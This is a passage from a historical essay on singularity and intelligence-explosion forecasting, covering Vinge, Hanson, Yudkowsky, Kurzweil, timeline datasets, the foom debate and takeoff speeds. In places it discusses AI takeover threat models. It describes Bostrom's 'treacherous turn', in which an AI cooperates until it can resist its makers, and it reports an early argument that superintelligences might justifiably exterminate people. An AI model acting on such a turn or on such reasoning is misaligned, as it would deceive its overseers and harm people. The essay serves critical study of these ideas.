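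Vinge conceded more on whether anyone could foresee what comes after the singularity. In 1993 he had written of "an opaque wall across the future". Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all. People can, so he thought they should be able to understand a good deal about minds better than their own. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. By then he claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied with this and tried to move the discussion on to speed.

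Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle" after Vinge restated the two claims and added that they left the form of the future entirely open. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast this would happen, but would not defend them.

This resembles the moving target Boudry describes, in which a bold claim becomes a modest one under criticism. The case is mild because Vinge said openly that he still held the stronger version of his claim about unknowability and that it rested on intuition. But the 1993 essay had been exciting because of its claims about dates and speed, and those claims never got a proper defence.

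In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) said that Vinge was busy, argued that a coherent analysis from a supporter should count too, and offered to supply one. Hanson asked why, if so many experts believed in explosive growth, he could find no published analysis in favour of it that had been through an editor. McCluskey (1998), another of the thirteen, doubted that more than half a dozen experts believed in it.

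### A word for activists

Yudkowsky had been impatient with the Extropians for some time. In November 1996, at seventeen, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine, saying nobody else on the list would. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he told his correspondent that "the concept of actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the Extropians. He also thought that intelligence-enhancing technologies were far more powerful than nanotechnology.

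An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 but did little with it. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, quotes Yudkowsky's recollection that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. The earlier definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity, while Yudkowsky also required activism.

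On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for Singularitarians, to open on 11 April. (Its charter says 11 March, apparently by mistake.) *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the members as interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He wanted researchers, science fiction writers and, above all, money, and promised to relax the standards of dedication for "any random millionaire" who was interested. The rules excluded discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky called such questions legitimate but referred them back to the Extropians. This separated the people deciding what to do from arguments about whether they should do it.

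*The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000 and revised in 2001, explain why he was in a hurry. He believed that nanotechnology would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war". He thought someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that it was better for the superintelligence to come first because an intelligence, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience. He argued that trying to ban nanotechnology would only hand it to rogue states and terrorists, and might lead to bans on AI as well. He also opposed delay because about 150,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to save them. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

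Most of this argument would hold even if the singularity were decades away, but it depends on superintelligence being less likely than nanotechnology to kill everyone. Otherwise there would be no point in racing to build it first. Yudkowsky thought it was less likely because he expected greater intelligence to bring better morals. In his 1998 comment, he had declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He reversed his position on the danger in the years that followed.

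Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment at the time, and took that as a reason to be careful. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was calling the singularity both good and almost inevitable, and that many of the most successful ideologies have made the same pair of claims, whether or not they were true. The novelist David Brin wrote that he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", treating a reason to hope for a singularity as evidence that one would happen.

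### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which forecast a singularity by 2021, also included a more cautious calculation that computers would match the human brain in about 2035. In 1997 a member of the Extropians list mentioned him "projecting 2008", seemingly for the first human-level AI in a laboratory. In 1998 he wore T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but explained that this was a target, not a prediction. He guessed that the singularity would happen between 2005 and 2030, the same range as Vinge's, and added that he would not be surprised if it happened the next day.

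The years 2005, 2008 and 2021 have all passed without a singularity. Only 2021 is clearly a failed forecast that Yudkowsky made in his own words, because 2005 was a target and 2008 comes from someone else's report. The range does not end until 2030, but it was wide enough to avoid most of the risk of error that his more exciting dates carried.

In *Major Technologies*, posted in January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) also expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. He called it the Horizon Storm or, for pessimists, the Horizon Wars. The previous year he had used "Horizon" for the period when the first beings smarter than humans begin to disrupt history. If he meant the same thing here, the forecast failed in January 2014. In the same post he named as the next invention on the scale of the computer collaborative filtering, in which a program recommends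 things to people because others with similar tastes liked them. Collaborative filtering became the basis of a great deal of online commerce, but its effect has been much smaller than the computer's.

The prediction of a nanotechnology war is harder to score. The *Principles* give no year for it, and it depends on a technology that still does not exist, so strictly speaking it has not failed. The reasoning built on it did fail. Yudkowsky called nanotechnology a "deadline" that AI research had to beat. A quarter of a century later, AI has advanced enormously, while machines that build anything atom by atom remain hypothetical. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later counted the nanotechnology forecasts against Yudkowsky.

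His boldest claim also had no calendar date. In September 1998 he told the list that he thought he could create an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability "inside of five years", given as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power it might take ten years, but a substantial fraction of the 1998 internet would be enough. He said he believed in the singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it."

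### What anyone could have checked in 1998

That claim could not be tested, because nobody was going to fund a teenager's project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But a smaller test was possible. If the obstacle was design and not computing power, a modest program that improved itself should have shown some acceleration on ordinary hardware. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already written such a program in the early 1980s. It was called EURISKO, and it invented rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it. No singularity occurred, which should barely change anyone's mind about the idea, given such a low estimate. But the way EURISKO's improvements ran out was evidence about self-improvement, and Yudkowsky's comment does not discuss it.

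Hanson proposed an even better test of the argument from computer speed. Yudkowsky's essay had used the same speed explosion that Chalmers later described, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. Hanson replied that if more thinking about hardware shortens the doubling time, it should already have done so, since far more people were designing computers in 1998 than fifty years before. He believed that doubling times had not shortened in proportion, and asked whether anyone had figures. Damien Sullivan, another list member, added that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, a feedback loop that had produced steady exponential growth.

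Yudkowsky answered that the calculation only illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation". He said it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which would make the real process faster. Quality might well matter more than speed, but adding more sources of acceleration doesn't answer Hanson's question of whether research gets harder as it progresses. The historical figures would have helped answer it, but nobody supplied them in the published selection of posts.

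Claims about the singularity could also be checked against astronomy. In 1998 Yudkowsky stated as a fact that every intelligent species that survives goes through a singularity, and that this happens all the time across the cosmos. Vinge had suggested that the universe looks dead because civilisations beyond their singularities are too strange to recognise. Bostrom disagreed in his comment. He expected a superintelligence to spread in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, which ought to be noticeable. If he was right, the quiet sky was evidence that singularities are rare or have not happened nearby. By the time of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had conceded that he couldn't think of any fate for an intelligent species that was consistent with the empty skies, but he still concluded that humanity should hurry.

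Vinge did the most to make his view testable. In reply to More, he described a world in which the singularity never comes because the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under it, going from a million units of computing power to a million million would only double what software could do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but used it to work out what people would see in each case. If programmers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in the language of animals or biology.

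That meant some time between 2008 and 2013, and it was a good prediction. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples and whose behaviour they often cannot predict, began to dominate AI around the end of that period. The prediction was also somewhat risky, because neural networks were an old idea that most AI researchers of the 1990s did not expect to succeed. It supports Vinge's view of how software would develop more than his view of what would follow, since a system can be grown rather than designed and still fail to improve itself. He named lasting technological unemployment as another symptom, but gave no rate or date by which to recognise it.

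Yudkowsky's moral claim was the hardest of all to refute with evidence. In his 1998 comment he argued that any rational objection to the singularity would also occur to the superintelligences it produced, and that they would act on it. If they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so good that the victim, with an upgraded mind, "would helpfully commit suicide". On this view no outcome could show that the singularity had been a mistake, since even human extinction would mean only that the superintelligences knew better. He recognized that the argument depended on moral questions having true answers for a superintelligence to find, and wrote that if they did not, "I could be suicidally wrong".

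## From hastening the singularity to guarding against it, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky originally wanted the Singularity Institute to make superintelligence arrive sooner. In about 2002 he stopped believing that an intelligence explosion would go well by default, though he still expected one. By 2013 the organisation was working on mathematics that might keep a superintelligence from killing everyone.

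### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to find the true answers about right and wrong and act on them, which assumes that a mind that discovers a moral truth will also care about it. He had also reasoned that if there were no such answers, a world in which AI kills everyone would be no worse than any other. This assumes that nothing people value matters without an objective standard.

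In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes giving this up in stages. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but still thought that if people survived, the singularity would follow and would be too smart to go wrong. By 2001 he had noticed that somebody would have to design an AI's goals deliberately, a problem he called Friendly AI. He did not slow down, because failure did not seem real to him. In late 2002 he looked again at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him.

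He credits an insight about optimization, which he explains in an essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his sense, an optimization process hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly jumbling the parts of a car would almost never produce something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars has a lot of optimization power. Evolution has it too, with efficient replication as its target. Neither example suggests that more power brings a better target. A superintelligence would be extremely good at getting what it aimed for, but people would benefit only if its makers had picked one of the few goals that are good for people.

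An argument changed his mind. He mentions no experiment and no AI system that had behaved badly. This counts less against him than it might, because his old belief also rested on argument and he had named its weak point in 1998. It still took him four years to act on that weakness, and he says that for six years he "hadn't been updating". He now had to tell other AI researchers that he was not ready to write code, which he says lowers a person's status in the field. His new position was also easier to refute in one respect, because human extinction would now count as a failure.

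*What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written six years after the reversal, still makes the same forecast of an explosion. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself in a sustained way, and would then rise to near the limits of its hardware. He argued from processor speed that this would look fast to people. A 2-gigahertz chip performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. If nobody knows how many steps an explosion takes, it would be something of a coincidence if the number fell within such a narrow range. However, the calculation counts only thinking, and as Max More had pointed out ten years earlier, an AI that has to wait for experiments or new chips gains little from a faster processor.

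In the same list he wrote that the default result was an AI with bad values. Researchers with shallow insights would build it, and its goals would drift as it made haphazard changes to itself, then freeze once it became smart enough to make changes reliably. A safe AI would need a guarantee that held through a billion successive self-modifications, and he did not think testing could provide one.

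A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked how much his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. This was the right question to ask. Yudkowsky had been sure that superintelligence would be good, and he now believed it would be bad, but he had reached both views through careful argument with little feedback from the world. His earlier error should therefore have made him less sure of the new view too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that he instead made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

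Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected under the same post that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on making AI friendly first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the destination is good. Both points were right, and together they roughly explain why the problem looked so bad to people who accepted the premises.

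### Kurzweil's dates and his grades

Ray Kurzweil had no such change of heart. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain that he gets his dates by treating biological evolution, technology and computing as parts of one exponential process, with Moore's law as a key input. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* dates the singularity itself to 2045, and both years are still in the future.

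Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind from progress by insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as the combined work of thousands of chip engineers. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea, which is why mathematicians seldom say when they will solve a famous problem. Extrapolating hardware progress therefore gives a date for AI only if AI needs no new ideas, and people who argue from Moore's law often don't argue for that assumption.

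Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which people can now grade. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009, rating 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 just below that. In a different count, he gave himself 127 out of 147.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted outsiders to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results. Nine people from LessWrong and Reddit took part, and one of them rated all 172 statements. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works, graded the list separately. In 2020 Armstrong organised the same exercise for the 2019 predictions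 with 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Graders | Year predicted | Sample | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 108 predictions | 94% | 6% at most |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 531 ratings of 172 statements | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 204 ratings of 171 statements | 30% | 57% |
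| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 3,078 ratings of 105 statements | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil and the others comes from how people count predictions. He had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so a prediction that most readers would call wrong got half marks. The rules in *Assessing Kurzweil* allowed this, since graders had to judge each statement alone and could not mark it down for being trivial. Graders also gave him two extra years, until 2011, but could not read a vague statement charitably just because it could be true.

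Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgment about his self-assessment is better supported than the one about his predictions. Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance because the statements were specific, but nobody worked out what a well-informed person in 1999 would have scored. Alex Knapp also graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes and, according to The New Atlantis, found most of them wrong. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that advances in computing would produce continued economic expansion, but 2009 was a year of deep recession.

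Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality, which he expected to be fully convincing to the touch. He also wrongly expected computer chips to use carbon nanotubes. A reader of Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and automatic translation, some of which had become good only a few years before the deadline. This is surprising, since his method starts from hardware. The grades show that he tends to predict things too early, which bears on his dates of 2029 and 2045. They provide very little evidence about whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves.

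### Sharing a stage

The followers of Kurzweil and of Yudkowsky met at the Singularity Summits, conferences that the Singularity Institute held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first was at Stanford, with Kurzweil as the main attraction. Sceptics came too, among them the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Yudkowsky used a talk at the 2007 Summit to distinguish the three schools of thought, which suggests he felt the audience badly needed this explained. Journalists such as John Horgan mixed up the two camps, which is understandable because both appeared on the same programme.

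The Summits also brought in people who went on to build AI. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010 and approached Peter Thiel there. Thiel, who had backed the Singularity Institute, became an early investor in their company, DeepMind.

### One project or the whole economy

Like the sceptics, Yudkowsky disliked Kurzweil's curves. When Robin Hanson estimated future growth from past growth, Yudkowsky called it "sheer Kurzweilian thinking". The two had disagreed since the 1990s. In 2008 they argued at length on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether an AI might suddenly improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, a scenario they called "foom".

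Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. Econlib (2013), in a notice of the book that resulted from their debate, sides with Hanson but wonders why he grants that superintelligence is plausible. Hanson also expected fast change. He extrapolated from the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and the two argued over the figure of an economy that doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. But he doubted that the growth would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the local scenario, in which a single AI and a small team begin with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and find a big innovation in software architecture that lets them race ahead.

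Hanson compared this to an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to spend millions on tools that help to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

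Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had left the most important part, the human brain, unchanged. People keep making discoveries that lead to further discoveries, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Evolution likewise produced cats and butterflies while its own mechanism hardly changed, apart from rare events such as the emergence of sexual reproduction. He thought an AI that understood its own code could rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries.

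He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes it at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, that distance grows exponentially. The example shows why feedback matters, though the economy already grows exponentially, and an explosion requires more than that. Yudkowsky claimed that any reasonable curve fitted to the history of evolution and science, and then fed back into itself, would come out either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was above some threshold.

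Yudkowsky answered the worry that each improvement might be exponentially harder than the last by arguing that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. He admitted that this was "mere analogic reasoning". Evolution's record shows that brains had room to improve under steady pressure, but AI researchers may still run out of good ideas. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory of his own, while economists had spent decades studying which innovations raise growth rates. But the economists' evidence came entirely from economies run by human brains, and Yudkowsky expected that condition to change.

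Hanson's approach had hidden assumptions as well. Armstrong and Sotala tested it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke, then Hanson's regular series of growth spurts would be an accident and no guide to the next one. They found that his model conflicted with many plausible views of this kind, while Moore's law seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

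Hanson listed what makes the winner of a race finish far ahead, and his list may be the most useful part of the debate. Competitors spread out more if success depends on a few crucial choices and if each win makes the next one easier, and less if information leaks and if they buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and gave it most of the weight. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AI systems should gain more from past wins than human teams with tools do.

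The two views lead to different predictions. If Yudkowsky was right, AI would have little effect on its own development until some project crossed the threshold, and that project might be small and secret. If Hanson was right, several firms would stay near the front, ideas would leak between them, and AI would visibly speed up the economy long before any one system could defeat the rest. When Yudkowsky allowed that an explosion might take two years, Hanson pointed out that anyone who noticed after one year would have another year to stop it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. Nobody could test these predictions in 2008, and both men could later claim some support from deep learning. They debated again in person in 2011 and still disagreed.

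### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at how well people had predicted AI. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, near enough to matter but too far off for forecasters to be proved wrong soon. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found little support for another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying: only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within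 five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. They concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than amateurs. They thought this unsurprising, since experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and nobody had received any feedback on the arrival of human-level AI.

The comparison between experts and amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave reasons counted as an amateur and a journalist who cited experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

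Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, 54% put AI 10 to 25 years away. So did 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. He still saw a tendency to favour those years in every group but the last, though it was not very strong among the other AI researchers, since 23% of them put AI more than 75 years away.

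Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, cleaned the data further by removing duplicates and entries that were not about human-level AI. That left 65 predictions, which AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* analyses. For predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. These groups had only 13 and 16 members, so the exact years mean little, but the 18-year gap does suggest that predictions depend on who makes them. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which may well explain the gap. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds that people who volunteer a prediction in public expect AI around a decade sooner than people who answer surveys, so anyone who learned about AI timelines from books, talks and blog posts was getting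 predictions that skewed early.

Forecasters before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead of them. Critics can fairly cite this as a sign that forecasters ignored evidence, but it is a weaker sign than it looks. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year can consistently say, year after year, that it is as likely as not to arrive within about 23 years. But they should lower the 3% if decades pass without AI or other signs of progress. The dataset cannot show whether forecasters lowered their estimates this way, because it mostly contains predictions by different people at different times. The six predictions from before 1980 all fell below the overall median of 30 years, so forecasters may have become somewhat more cautious after the first disappointments.

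The Singularity Institute, where Sotala worked, had commissioned the data. He and Armstrong concluded that people should be much less certain of any AI timeline, including those of the Institute's own supporters. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up, applied the same tools to sceptics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as well as to Kurzweil.

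### Karnofsky's critique and the new name

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He did not dismiss the risk from AI, but he thought the Institute's plan might make it worse, because an extremely powerful AI pursuing a supposedly safe goal would be a disaster if the theory behind the goal contained any error.

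He also asked why advanced AI had to act on goals. Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. A far more intelligent program could work the same way, and people could use such a "tool" to study how to make AI safe. Karnofsky thought the Institute had neglected this possibility, and that its scenario needed more things to be true at once than its supporters realised. If five independent assumptions each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

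He was harsher about the organisation, saying that it had few impressive endorsements and seldom tested its ideas in ways that could count against them. He also said that its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had achieved little that showed it.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run. Yudkowsky answered the point about tools. He argued that a driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a superintelligent program's plan for something really difficult, so somebody would still have to make sure the program was searching for the right kind of plan. This is a good reply to the claim that tools would be safe, but it gives less support to the claim that an AI will have goals of its own. For that claim, it mattered which kind of system people would build, and neither side could settle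 that by argument.

At the end of 2012 the Institute sold the Singularity Summit, along with the right to its name, to Singularity University, a business Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name distanced it somewhat from Kurzweil, but the Institute still forecast an intelligence explosion. Later that year it published a long technical report by Yudkowsky on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

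## Deep learning against the older expectations, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. The book became a bestseller and introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion to readers who had never heard of the Extropians or the Singularity Institute. Elon Musk recommended it, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom kept I. J. Good's argument but largely avoided the word "singularity", because he thought that people had used it in too many senses and that it had picked up an air of techno-utopian prophecy.

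Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they would last. In AI Impacts' summary of his definitions, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He considered a slow takeoff unlikely but gave no probabilities for the three. For the arrival of human-level AI, he reported expert surveys whose median answers gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and said he would put more weight on later dates himself. Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2022, as anyone who held the median views should have expected. They should then have lowered their 50% for 2040 to about 44% (40/90), leaving aside any evidence from AI progress in those years.

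### What people expected and what came

Bostrom allowed for many routes to superintelligence, so the older view is easier to test in the form Yudkowsky defended against Robin Hanson in 2008. In Yudkowsky's version, a small team would write a program that understood its own code. The program would rewrite itself, its abilities would jump, and everyone else would get little warning.

From about 2012, the fastest progress in AI came from a different method, deep learning. Engineers set up a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run an algorithm that gradually changes the numbers to reduce the network's errors. The finished network does not edit the code that trained it. Up to 2022, people still did almost all the research that made each network better than the last.

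Small teams also turned out to need rich partners, because large networks need more computing power than a small group can afford. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Yudkowsky's picture was more accurate about the number of people, since OpenAI had only a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The gains were steadier than he had suggested, at least by one measure. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power to train it. A tenfold increase, used efficiently, cut the error by about 11%. Developers could extend the curve to estimate how well the next model would predict text before they trained it. Particular skills improved less steadily, so both sides could find examples to support their views. GPT-3, OpenAI's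 largest model that year, got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while a version one-thirteenth the size got fewer than 10% right.

The public also had years of warning, in the sense that anyone could try the products. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. This counts against Yudkowsky's idea of a secret project more than against Bostrom, whose book describes decades of increasingly useful commercial AI. In that scenario, each improvement in the safety record further discredits those who warn of danger, until a system strong enough to resist its makers stops cooperating, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Because his scenario is compatible with any number of safe products, their safety is not evidence for it.

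In conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended to Hanson. But he did not conclude that an intelligence explosion was less likely. His firm prediction was about AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which no system in 2021 came close to. He was less sure what would happen below that level.

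Strictly speaking, his forecast had not failed. But a world in which several companies stay near the front, share methods and make predictable gains was more probable on Hanson's account than on his, so he should have moved at least somewhat towards Hanson's view. Instead he changed his mind about how powerful simple methods were and kept the threshold. This led to no new predictions that anyone could check before a system crossed that threshold. MIRI did change its plans. In 2020 it said that a research programme it had begun in 2017, partly to find alternatives to deep learning that people could understand better, had largely failed.

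### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In October 2017 DeepMind described a stronger and simpler successor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo had trained on expert games and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It became superhuman in three days.

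Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies to matter more than an AI's basic design, which both men called its architecture. But DeepMind, a single laboratory, had improved its program after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go, and had not bought parts from a wide market. Computer Go had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without any self-improvement.

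Yudkowsky also admitted that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He still concluded that he had been right all along, because reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. That is a reasonable argument about speed in one game, but the lost bet also shows that his theory had not predicted the outcome.

Hanson replied that he had never denied fast progress in narrow domains, and that the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line through data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, but most software still needed complicated combinations of tools, and he expected that human-level AI would too. He thought average progress across all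 domains had been slow enough that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries.

Commenters on Hanson's reply asked what would change each side's mind. One who found Hanson more convincing suggested long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. This was a good test, and the next three years provided some of that evidence. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but had nearly the same design, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. That counts against Hanson's claim about complexity, and his timeline of "centuries" now looks much too long.

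He did better on whether a leader could keep its lead. Yudkowsky had suggested that nobody else could quickly build AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had special chips or unusual expertise. About seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook released a free program based on DeepMind's published methods. It had won all 14 of its games against top professionals.

The exchange does poorly on the first of the four questions about forecasts, whether anyone stated the prediction in advance, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had said before 2017 what a Go program would show. Neither gave a probability afterwards, so nobody can tell whether his confidence changed. Yudkowsky did propose a useful procedure. He suggested that if Hanson's side now wanted to claim that the real world contains facts that even a fast learner could not learn quickly, it should write down that assumption and watch for evidence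 against it. Yudkowsky's side could have done the same with its threshold.

### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took the danger from AI seriously but did not expect a sudden jump in its capabilities. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that progress would accelerate across many firms over years, rather than through a breakthrough within a small group. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one that already transforms the economy.

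The main objection to expecting gradual AI progress comes from human evolution. Human brains seem only modestly different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets, so perhaps a small improvement in AI could also make a huge difference. Christiano answered that evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets, and that technology arose as a side effect once brains could accumulate culture. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every step, so they should find the intermediate ones. This answer is persuasive if usefulness grows smoothly with effort, but much less so if some essential ability does not work until all its parts are in place.

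Christiano proposed an economic definition to make the dispute testable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. He expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, which Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff, so people with the same forecast could disagree about whether to call it slow.

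In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about the years before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected weaker systems to have already changed the world radically by then. This made his view easier to refute than Yudkowsky's, because it would be wrong if an AI suddenly took over after little had changed in the economy.

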